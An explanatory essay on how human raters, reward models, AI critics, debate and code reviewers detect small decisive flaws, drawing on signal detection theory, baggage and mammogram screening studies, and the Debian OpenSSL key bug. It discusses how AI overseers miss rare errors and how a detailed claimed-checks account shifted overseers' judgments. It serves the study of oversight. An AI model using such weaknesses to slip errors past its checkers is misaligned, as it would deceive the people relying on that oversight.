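# Small Flaws with Large Consequences: How Well Raters, Reward Models, Critics, Debate and Code Review Catch Them

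## What a small decisive flaw is and how its detection is measured

Some errors change very little of a text and a great deal of its correctness. Suppose a program adds up twelve monthly payments, which it keeps in a list under the numbers 0 to 11. A loop goes through the list for as long as a counter stays below twelve:

`for (i = 0; i < 12; i++) total = total + payment[i];`

Suppose a programmer types `i <= 12` ("at most") where the task calls for `i < 12` ("less than"). The program is only one character longer, but the loop runs a thirteenth time and adds whatever number is stored in memory just after the list. If that number is zero, the total is right and the tests pass. On another machine the number may not be zero, and someone's annual bill could be off by thousands.

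A *small decisive flaw* is an error that changes little of the visible text but makes the work wrong in a way that matters, such as a dropped "not" in a dosage instruction or a false step in an otherwise sound proof. Some are *omissions*, where every line present is correct but a necessary line is missing. These flaws are hard to catch because both human and machine checkers rely heavily on the *surface*, meaning everything they can see without checking the content, including wording, length, formatting, tone and the size of an edit. The surface is nearly useless for detecting these flaws, though it is often a fair guide to other errors because careless work tends to look careless.

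The size of the visible change and the size of the consequence can vary independently:

| | Small consequence | Large consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Small visible change | A misspelt word in a comment | `<=` in place of `<` |
| Large visible change | New names for every variable, same results | A new loop that averages the payments instead of adding them |

A test that compares good work with obviously worse work runs along the diagonal of this table, from top left to bottom right, because the bad version both looks different and is wrong. An overseer that passes may have judged by appearance alone, and if it fails, nobody can tell whether the content or the appearance misled it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found this fault in earlier tests of the models that score AI answers. To save money, the builders often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse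 one from a weak model, so style and correctness varied together.

The remedy is to hold the size of the error fixed. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of voice assistants that mishear their users, keeps the number and type of word edits constant and varies whether the altered word is a number or negation, or only a function word. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a language model grades single-character errors in scanned text by how much they harm the meaning. The most severe grade goes to edits that leave a valid sentence, fit the context and cannot be noticed from the text alone.

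An overseer can respond more to correctness than to surface features, though. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) had a large language model guess whether it had written an answer itself. Changing whether the answer was correct affected the guesses much more than adding a formatting prefix did, even though the question was only about authorship.

### The overseers

A *human rater* reads answers from an AI model and records which of two is better, or whether a single answer is correct. These judgments become training data. Raters often work under time pressure and on subjects they do not know well.

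The usual way to train on such verdicts is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. No step in this loop checks whether an answer is true. If a rater prefers an answer with a hidden error, training rewards the error along with the rest of the answer, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar errors.

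That second model is the *reward model*. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number without reasons, so a low score does not show where the fault is. Liu and colleagues describe how developers use it as a stand-in for human judgment during RLHF and to pick the best of several candidate answers.

A *critic* is an AI model that writes out what is wrong with a piece of work, for a person or another model to act on. They can check each complaint, which a score alone does not allow. Some complaints may be about problems that do not exist.

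In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may know much less than either of them. Each debater has a strong incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge does not have to find them unaided. The judge then decides whether each objection holds.

A *code reviewer*, human or AI, reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Reviewers mostly work from a *diff*, which shows the lines added and removed, so a two-line change looks small even when its effects are large.

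### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The *hit rate* is the share of real flaws that an overseer reports. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it reports as flawed. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are correct, and the *base rate* is the share of items that are flawed in the first place. A worked example shows why one needs all four. Two reviewers go through the same 1,000 answers, of which 20 are flawed:

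| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Flaws caught, out of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 980 sound answers | 98 | about 10 |
| Precision | 16% | about 50% |
| d′ (explained below) | 2.56 | 2.33 |

Reviewer A catches nearly every flaw, but five out of six of its alarms are false. Reviewer B misses half the flaws, and half of its alarms are false. Plain accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. A judges about 90% of the answers correctly and B about 98%, but a reviewer who approved all 1,000 without reading them would also score about 98%.

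Signal detection theory separates two things that these figures mix, namely how well an overseer can tell flawed work from sound work and how readily the overseer raises an alarm. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception and later to jurors, radiologists and factory inspectors. Each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound work looks odd and some flawed work looks fine. The overseer raises an alarm whenever suspicion passes a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires reducing the overlap.

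*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two groups lie, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 10% becomes −1.28 and 1% becomes −2.33. A's d′ is therefore 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and B's is 0 + 2.33 = 2.33. An overseer that cannot tell flawed work from sound has a d′ of zero. A and B have similar d′ values and differ mainly in threshold. If B lowered its threshold until it flagged 10% of sound answers, its hit rate would rise to about 85%, or 17 of the 20 flaws.

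That conclusion assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for flawed and sound work. This may well be false, because some flaws are glaring and others almost invisible, so suspicion could easily vary more among flawed items. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that the d′ of airport security officers fell when they followed an instruction to raise alarms more readily, which should not happen if d′ measures sensitivity alone. A corrected measure, which takes the spread for harmless bags to be 0.6 of the spread for dangerous ones, stayed constant. Under the same correction, A scores 2.49 and B scores 1.69, so A is clearly the better reviewer. Determining which model is right requires graded confidence ratings, or results from the same reviewer at several thresholds,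 because one hit rate and one false alarm rate per reviewer are not enough.

Judging overseers by their hits alone is a mistake, which d′ corrects by also counting false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve AI models the code for small digital circuits, one at a time, and asked whether each circuit met its specification. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits, but their false alarm rates ran from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty circuits and rejected 58.8% of the sound ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. Their d′ values are about 1.9 and 3.9, so the model with more misses was far better at telling faulty circuits from sound ones. A model that rejects most circuits will also score some hits by accident. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

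An overseer's threshold can also shift unintentionally. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI overseers check restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. They varied only how they presented the case, chiefly the length of an attached account of the checks that the recommending assistant claimed to have made. The pooled hit rate stayed between 99.3% and 100%, but the most susceptible overseer's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a threshold shift. With hit rates so close to 100%, however, d′ depends on a handful of misses, so some loss of sensitivity could have gone undetected.

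Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the base rate of flaws. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were flawed instead of 20, reviewer A's precision would be 90% rather than 16%, with no change in how A reviews. Many experiments use equal numbers of flawed and sound items, so the precision they measure does not carry over to work in which flaws are rare.

### Choosing between two versions

To make sure that an overseer reacts only to the flaw, experimenters use *minimal pairs*, two versions of a work that differ only in that flaw. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two sentences with a single grammatical difference, one acceptable and the other not. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) identifies the labels as the method's weak point, because native speakers do not always agree that the "wrong" sentence is wrong. Labels for code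 can also be wrong. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of circuit designs, one sound and one faulty, and found six in which the "faulty" circuit was logically correct and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

An overseer can see the two versions of a pair separately or side by side, and side by side is easier. A reviewer with a single answer has to decide how much suspicion is too much. A reviewer with two only has to pick the more suspicious one, and needs no threshold. Under the equal-spread assumption one can calculate what follows. The difference between the two impressions averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because each impression brings its own noise of one standard deviation and the variances add. The choice is correct whenever the difference comes out above zero, so

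pair accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of a d′ of 2, which corresponds to 92% correct choices.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the hit rate on single answers from accuracy on pairs. An overseer that picks the better of two versions 75% of the time has a d′ of √2 × 0.674, or about 0.95. If it judges single answers and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound ones, its hit rate is Φ(0.95 − 1.28), or about 37%. On the 1,000 answers above, it would catch seven of the 20 flaws and raise 98 false alarms. The real drop in performance from pairs to single answers could be larger, because seeing two nearly identical texts side by side also shows the overseer where to look, an effect the formula does not include.

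In most experiments, AI judges do better when they compare answers than when they grade each one alone. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, seeing both answers at once improved judges' agreement with human preferences by up to 18 percentage points. Coarse scoring scales may be part of the reason. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used such a coarse scale that it gave identical scores to 67% of pairs, and a direct comparison recovered differences that the ties had hidden.

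Comparison can also fail. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges gave the paired answers average scores that differed by less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners when they had to, and often picked differently on a repeat. In Mahmud's tests, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs when the two circuits swapped places. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the √2 advantage holds for detecting a faint signal but sometimes fails when people have to tell two kinds of thing apart. The conversion from 75% to 37% is therefore approximate. It still matters because ordinary review offers no correct version for comparison.

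### Planted and natural flaws

Experimenters need to know where the flaws are to calculate a hit rate. They can plant flaws or use ones that arose in ordinary work and that someone later confirmed.

The experimenter knows where a *planted flaw* is and what it is, and chooses how severe to make it. Testing on the unaltered original gives the false alarm rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses this design, with one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with errors of set types and severities. Planting flaws also takes little effort. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with inserted bugs, acknowledges that mistakes language models make on their own would be more realistic, but describes collecting them at scale as infeasible.

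Planted flaws may not resemble the ones that matter. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a set of machine-learning programs with inserted bugs, rates the realism of its bugs from 1 to 5. The lowest rating goes to open sabotage under a made-up comment, and the highest to mistakes an honest researcher could make. One such mistake is treating the output of a sorting function as the items' ranks when it actually lists where each item stood before the sort. The detection rate for open sabotage is a poor guide to the rate for realistic mistakes.

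Natural flaws have been harder to catch than planted ones where researchers have compared them directly. Mahmud had 42 circuit designs with both a planted bug and a real one from an AI code generator. The twelve reviewer models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504. Each planted bug was a single change, such as a swapped operator, and was often a smaller edit than the real one. Mahmud tentatively suggests that the real bugs were harder to catch because they sat in code that a model had generated to look right. If so, detection depends on how well a flaw fits the surrounding code, and small size alone does not hide it.

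*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with the kinds of planted error that an AI judge had to spot, compared with 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. The 70% to 90% range overstates how well the system detected planted errors, because it also withheld a third or more of the correct answers before errors were planted in them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar pattern in reward models, which had more difficulty marking down false answers that a language model gave without being told to make errors than those it gave when told to slip in subtle ones.

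Careful planting may narrow the gap between planted and natural flaws. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts tried to distinguish naturally occurring bugs from ones a language model had inserted, and there was no evidence that they could do so reliably. This counters the objection that planted bugs are obviously artificial, but it doesn't show that the two kinds are equally easy to catch.

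*Natural flaws* have a different weakness. Data sets include only those that somebody eventually found, so a hit rate on confirmed natural flaws is probably too high, by an unknown amount. False alarm rates are uncertain too, because an alarm about apparently sound work may point to a real flaw that no one has confirmed yet. Mahmud's circuits avoid most of this because the bugs were mostly natural and a simulator could check every circuit, flagged or not. Of the 114 bugs that remained after the six exclusions, 97 arose naturally and engineers inserted the other 17 by hand. This approach works only where a machine can test the result, which is possible for a good deal of code but very little prose.

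## Baggage screening: why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, as they are in airport, clinic and factory inspections. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where "prevalence" means the base rate. Most of the evidence comes from *visual search*, in which someone scans a picture for a target among other objects.

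Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew wide attention to the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Nature, 2005). They showed people pictures of jumbled objects, somewhat like X-rayed bags, and asked whether each picture contained a tool. People could look for as long as they liked, and after answering they learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

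Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with a middle step. Their pictures held 3 to 18 objects, such as toys, birds and clothing, and sometimes a hammer or a saw. Ten people produced these results:

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
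| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

The d′ values are calculated from the averaged rates with the formula in the previous section. They hardly change, while misses triple and false alarms fall by a factor of ten. An overseer whose threshold rises while sensitivity stays the same would produce this pattern.

### Stopping early and asking for more evidence

A person searching a picture repeatedly decides whether the object in view is the target and, if it isn't, whether to keep looking. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which each decision has its own threshold. After a long run of pictures without a target, people come to expect the next one not to have one either. They give up sooner, so their eyes may never reach the target. They also want more evidence before they say "present", so they may look straight at the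 target and dismiss it.

Eye tracking shows both kinds of miss. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched displays of 24 characters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the displays. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that had one, and in about 14% they looked at it but still answered "absent". When they correctly answered "absent", they had looked at only 16 or 17 of the 24 characters on average.

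Asking for more evidence is reasonable when targets are rare, and signal detection theory gives the amount. Suppose an overseer wants to make as few errors as possible and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The overseer should then raise an alarm whenever a flaw is more likely than not. Before any inspection the odds of a flaw are p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. In the equal-spread model, a suspicion x standard deviations above the midpoint between the sound and flawed averages multiplies those odds by e^(d′x). The odds reach one to one at

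x = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a base rate of 50%, x is zero. Reviewer A from the previous section had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which gave a d′ of 2.56. If the base rate falls to 1%, A's best threshold moves up by 1.8 standard deviations, which lowers the hit rate to 30% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%. On 1,000 items with ten flaws, A now makes about eight errors (seven misses and one false alarm). The old threshold would have produced 100 (one miss and 99 false alarms). The new threshold is much better if all errors are equally bad, but it would be terrible if the ten flaws were bombs, because A would miss seven of them instead of one.

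Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing low prevalence (mostly 2% to 5%) with prevalence near 50%. Low prevalence raised the threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero. The true threshold shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

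The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback almost always confirms that there was nothing there. Without feedback the effect shrinks, and it reverses in some tasks where people sort items into categories. In those tasks, as clear cases become rare, people start to include borderline ones in the category. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn of their mistakes.

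### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses were slips in responding: someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may see the hammer and press "absent" anyway. They gave another ten people a key that let them reverse their previous answer. At 2% prevalence, this group missed 27% of the tools at first and 10% after corrections. Of all corrections, 94% fixed misses. More than half of the misses were slips that people noticed within moments. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses once people can correct themselves.

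That conclusion is too strong for the data. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% at the highest prevalence to 10% at the lowest, while false alarms fell from 0.80% to 0.03%. A higher threshold for reporting a target would produce both changes, and ten people are too few to rule out that explanation. Later work also found that the correction key made only a marginal difference when the search was hard, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*.

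Speed alone does not explain the effect either. When Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, misses stayed fairly high, although Fleck and Mitroff object that people may have waited before starting to search. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010, abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*) ran a cleaner test by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags. If the effect came from a habitual key press, people should have hit "present" very quickly. False alarms rose, but the "present" answers got no faster. In a second experiment, as prevalence rose and fell, the threshold and the time people took to say "absent" changed with it, but d′ did not.

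Slips probably matter most in quick, easy tasks. People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took under three seconds per picture, whereas a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and has plenty of time to notice pressing the wrong key. If slips were the only reason people miss rare targets, radiologists should not have this problem.

### Radiologists and factory inspectors

Radiologists also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in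 the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have reduced the difference between the settings. The error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, which suggests that something besides a threshold shift was involved. Clinic readers could have ended their searches before looking at all the evidence, but with 50 cancers the gap may also be noise.

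Other studies of radiologists had different results. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither radiologists nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, though a reanalysis found that their confidence ratings had shifted as expected if their threshold had changed. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

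Factory inspection has been studied for longer. Error rates of 20% to 30% are common, and inspectors pass defective parts more often than they reject good ones. Rates as low as one in a thousand occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Inspectors differ greatly from one another, no defect is found by all of them, and an inspector may miss a defect that they found on another day. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports a test of 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts for Sandia National Laboratories. Their hit rate was not far above the industry average of 80%, and they achieved it by rejecting many good parts as well. None of these figures separates the effect of rarity from the effects of faint defects, fatigue or poor working conditions. The usual advice is to train inspectors in how to search as well as in the formal procedure, give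 them a fixed search strategy, and supply well-calibrated equipment and overlays.

### What helps and what it costs

Many plausible remedies have failed. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that people searched no more thoroughly when they could see which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Forced delays did not remove the gap in detection between rare and common targets. Filming people improved their detection overall but left that gap.

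One change of instructions did remove the effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the object that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. Like a choice between two versions of an answer, this task needs no threshold, but in real screening it would flag an object in every bag. The effect came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people said whether the chosen object was a target.

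Of seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of practice with frequent targets increased the detection of rare ones, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People searched through a short block with many targets and immediate feedback, then went back to the ordinary work. False alarms also rose, as one would expect from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

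Airports already use a related method called *Threat Image Projection*, which many countries require. Software inserts the image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Agencies use the system mainly to train screeners and to find those who need more training, but the inserted images also make threats appear more common, which might improve detection.

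Becker and colleagues tested this idea on students by scattering 50 test displays with feedback among the real ones. In the eye-tracking experiment, the hit rate on real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no detectable change in false alarms. The students looked sooner at characters that resembled the usual test target, but did not search more of each display. In an earlier experiment with a single target, test displays and a burst of practice worked about equally well, again without more false alarms. But people searching for a T among Ls raise so few false alarms that a small increase would be hard to detect, and bags contain many more ambiguous shapes.

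The test displays add considerable time. Adding 50 of them to 150 real displays, about 30 of which had a target, increased the work by a third, and people found only two or three more targets. In the single-target experiment, people also took about 8% longer to declare a real display empty. A more serious limit is that when all the test displays contained one target, such as the T, and none contained the O, people got better at detecting the T but not the O.

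In theory, a *second independent reader* works better. Suppose two readers each have the clinic's error rates, 30% misses and 20% false alarms, and a patient is called back if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss a cancer only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but false alarms rise to 36% and every image takes twice the labour. Results are mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite one study by Kunar and colleagues in which it did, and Wolfe's 2007 experiments, in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

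The independence assumption is doubtful because some targets are hard for everyone. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people saw each display twice, and they missed the target both times far more often when it was hard to see (17.8% against 4.8%). A second person might do better than the same person looking again, but probably not as well as the multiplication suggests. The same doubt applies when developers pool several AI reviewers.

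### Checking AI output

As AI models make fewer mistakes, the people who check them are likely to miss a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a checker's miss rates match those Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured. If 500 of 1,000 answers are flawed, the checker misses 7%, or 35. If a better model gets only ten wrong, the checker misses 30%, or three. Users are still much better off, but the errors that reach them fall only about twelve-fold, while the model's errors fall fifty-fold. A developer who still relied on the 7% miss rate, measured when half the answers were wrong, would expect less than one missed error instead of three.

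Applying these findings about pictures to text and code is an inference. Neither Caruso and colleagues (2026) nor Becker and colleagues (2026) tested people checking AI output. A research grant listed by Grantome funds a more closely related test of whether low prevalence helps explain why AI tools for clinicians have been less effective in use than theory predicts. In that setting, however, the AI helps a person search, and the person isn't inspecting the AI's output.

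The effect may be smaller in text. A checker who has to read every line cannot skip part of an answer as easily as part of a picture, and should rarely press the wrong key by accident. If checkers seldom find out what they missed, their threshold for reporting a flaw may also rise less than in the laboratory, or even fall.

Checkers may miss a rare *type* of flaw even when flaws as a whole are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A checker used to catching wrong dates and invented references might do just as badly with a missing "not". Planting test errors among the answers could help, but Becker's results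 suggest that the planted errors would have to include missing "not"s.

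## Code review: two lines in Debian's OpenSSL, and what human and AI reviewers catch

Unlike a screener looking at an image that contains a gun, code reviewers often can't see what makes a change wrong, because the problem can depend on code that the diff doesn't show. A well-known case comes from Debian, a free operating system that volunteers put together from thousands of separately written programs. In 2006 a Debian maintainer disabled two lines of OpenSSL, a library that many of those programs use for encryption. For almost two years afterwards, Debian machines made secret keys that a stranger could guess.

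### Two lines in a random number generator

OpenSSL makes its keys from random numbers, so a key is only as hard to guess as those numbers. OpenSSL computes them from a *pool* of scrambled bytes. Programs feed unpredictable material into the pool, usually from the operating system's own source of randomness. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the pool is. With n bits of entropy, an attacker has to consider about 2ⁿ possibilities.

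In April 2006 a Debian user, Richard Kettlewell, filed Debian's *Bug#363516* (2006) under the title "valgrind-clean the RNG". Valgrind is a tool that watches a program run and warns when it reads memory that nothing has written to yet. Such reads are usually mistakes. In OpenSSL they were harmless, but the warnings got in the way of people who were debugging their own programs. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, traced the warnings to two places in one file. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, reproduces the code. Lines 247 and 467 contain the same call:

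```
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

The call mixes `j` bytes from memory called `buf` into the pool. On line 467, in the function that returns random numbers, `buf` is the space the function is about to fill with its output. Until then it holds only leftover data, so ignoring it does almost no harm. An earlier programmer had already set the compiler to skip this line during testing with Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind, and had left the comment "purify complains" beside it.

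Line 247 is in the function that adds material to the pool, and in this function `buf` holds that material. Edge explains that without the line, programs can keep supplying randomness but none of it enters the pool. Kettlewell's report covered only the harmless line. Roeckx noticed the same call higher up in the file and disabled both.

Before disabling the two lines, Roeckx showed them to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list and proposed the change. He wrote that he had "no idea" how it would affect the random number generator, but that as far as he could tell, it might leave the pool with somewhat less entropy (Klimov, 2008, *The perils of security tools*). A member of the OpenSSL team named Ulf answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them", according to *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008).

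Debian closed the bug report on 14 May 2006. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, dates the first vulnerable package to 17 September 2006. Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008.

### Counting the keys

After the change, almost the only thing that differed between runs of a program was its *process number*, which the operating system assigns to each running program. These numbers went up to 32,767, so on an affected system `ssh-keygen`, which makes keys for logging in to other machines, could produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size, according to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008). Different kinds of processor led to different sets of keys. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives a total of 294,912 for each key size, which is nine times 32,768.

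That is about 18 bits of entropy. Designers of such systems commonly aim for 128 bits, which would take an attacker 2¹¹⁰ times as many guesses. An attacker also didn't have to try the whole set, because a machine often makes its identifying key at startup, when few programs have run and process numbers are still low. According to a passage that a reader quoted under Edge's article, Metasploit, a project that publishes attack tools, therefore advised trying process numbers below 200 first.

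The weakness also spread to machines that had never run the faulty library, because people had copied weak keys to them. DSA keys became unsafe merely by being used on an affected machine, because each DSA signature relies on a secret random number. The Debian Wiki page on the incident covers mail servers, private networks and the Tor anonymity service, among other things. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers after the announcement and found vulnerable certificates on 751 of them. Heninger cites figures from five years later in which 31,111 machines, about one in 300, still accepted logins under weak keys of their own.

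### Why the change looked harmless

The diff disabled the same short line in two places, one of which already had a comment that seemed to justify disabling it. The stated reason was also true, since both functions could receive uninitialized memory and Valgrind's warnings about it were accurate. A reviewer could have confirmed all of this from the diff and the bug report. To see the harm, the reviewer had to open the function containing line 247, notice that its whole job was to add `buf` to the pool, and find out which other parts of the library relied on it. The remaining active lines were all correct after the change, and the flaw was an omission.

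Ordinary testing wouldn't have helped much either. Each key was valid and looked as random as any other, so the fault appeared only when someone compared keys from many machines. If every process number were equally likely, about 1.18 × √32,767, or 213, keys of one type and size would give an even chance that two matched. Process numbers cluster, so fewer keys would probably have been enough, but developers don't normally collect other people's keys. A machine-checked proof would have caught the flaw only if someone had specified that material given to line 247's function must reach the pool.

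The review was also thin. Roeckx described the change he wanted to make but didn't post a finished patch, and he didn't mention that it would go to all Debian users. *Security Flaws in Free Software* suggests that Ulf may have thought Roeckx was asking about a special debugging version. Klimov guesses that nobody at OpenSSL looked up the code, which would mean that the only outside check was of the change's description.

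Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, treats the episode as a failure of two projects to work together, and both were partly to blame. Nothing in the OpenSSL code explained why the warnings were tolerated. Eric Young, who wrote the original version, accepted part of the blame for this in a message that Laurie (2008) quotes in the same mailing-list discussion as Klimov's. A later Debian patch disables only the second line, and by then a comment beside it explained the warnings. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is the account of a programmer who found the flaw nearly a year before it was announced and told nobody.

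### What inspectors catch when researchers know the answer

Probably no one at OpenSSL read the function, so the Debian case can't show how often a careful reader would have caught the flaw. Researchers have run experiments on that question since the 1970s, when code review was a formal meeting. Michael Fagan of IBM described the procedure in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A moderator leads a team of about four people, who study the code beforehand and then go through it together while one of them paraphrases it aloud. They record errors and leave the repairs for later. In one business program Fagan reports on, inspections found 82% of all the errors that came to light. The true hit rate was probably lower, as usual with natural flaws, because errors that no one ever found aren't counted.

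Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared reading with testing in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987). Their 74 participants, 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students, looked for known faults in small programs. Each person used three methods on different programs: reading the code and working out, piece by piece, what it did; testing the program against its specification without seeing the code; and testing it until every statement had run at least once.

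The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. But in one group of students, reading did no better than testing against the specification, and in another all three methods did equally well. Reading was the best method for faults in how parts of a program pass information to each other, and the Debian flaw was of this kind. Testing against the specification was better for faults in the order in which a program does things.

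How reviewers read may also affect what they catch. A *checklist* gives every reviewer the same general questions. In *scenario-based reading*, each reviewer follows a procedure for finding one class of fault, so the team divides up the search. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tried both on 48 graduate students inspecting descriptions of what a program should do. Teams with scenarios found about 35% more faults than the others. Checklists were no better than leaving people to their own methods. Reviewers with a scenario found more of the faults it targeted and no fewer of the rest, which suggests that the other reviewers had wasted some of their effort. However, some later replications found no such advantage, and the students were inspecting prose rather than code.

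The group meeting didn't help in that experiment. Teams found a few new faults when they met, but they lost about as many because a member who had found one alone didn't get it recorded.

Review today is usually lighter. A few colleagues read a diff on a screen when they have time, and mostly comment on how easy the code will be to maintain. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They collected the two groups separately, so the numbers don't show what share of flaws reviewers catch. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched many directories or a file with a long history of edits, and less likely to miss it when the review took longer. They also did better on bug fixes, whereas Yang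 and colleagues later found that AI reviewers did worse on them.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change that contained vulnerabilities. Telling reviewers to pay attention to security made them about eight times as likely to find one. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve on this, even when the researchers tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the change. So the developers apparently knew enough to recognise the problem but weren't looking for it. The instruction may also have made them more willing to report a problem, since it hints that there is one to find. Roeckx framed his question on the mailing list around debugging, which directed attention away from security.

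### AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed

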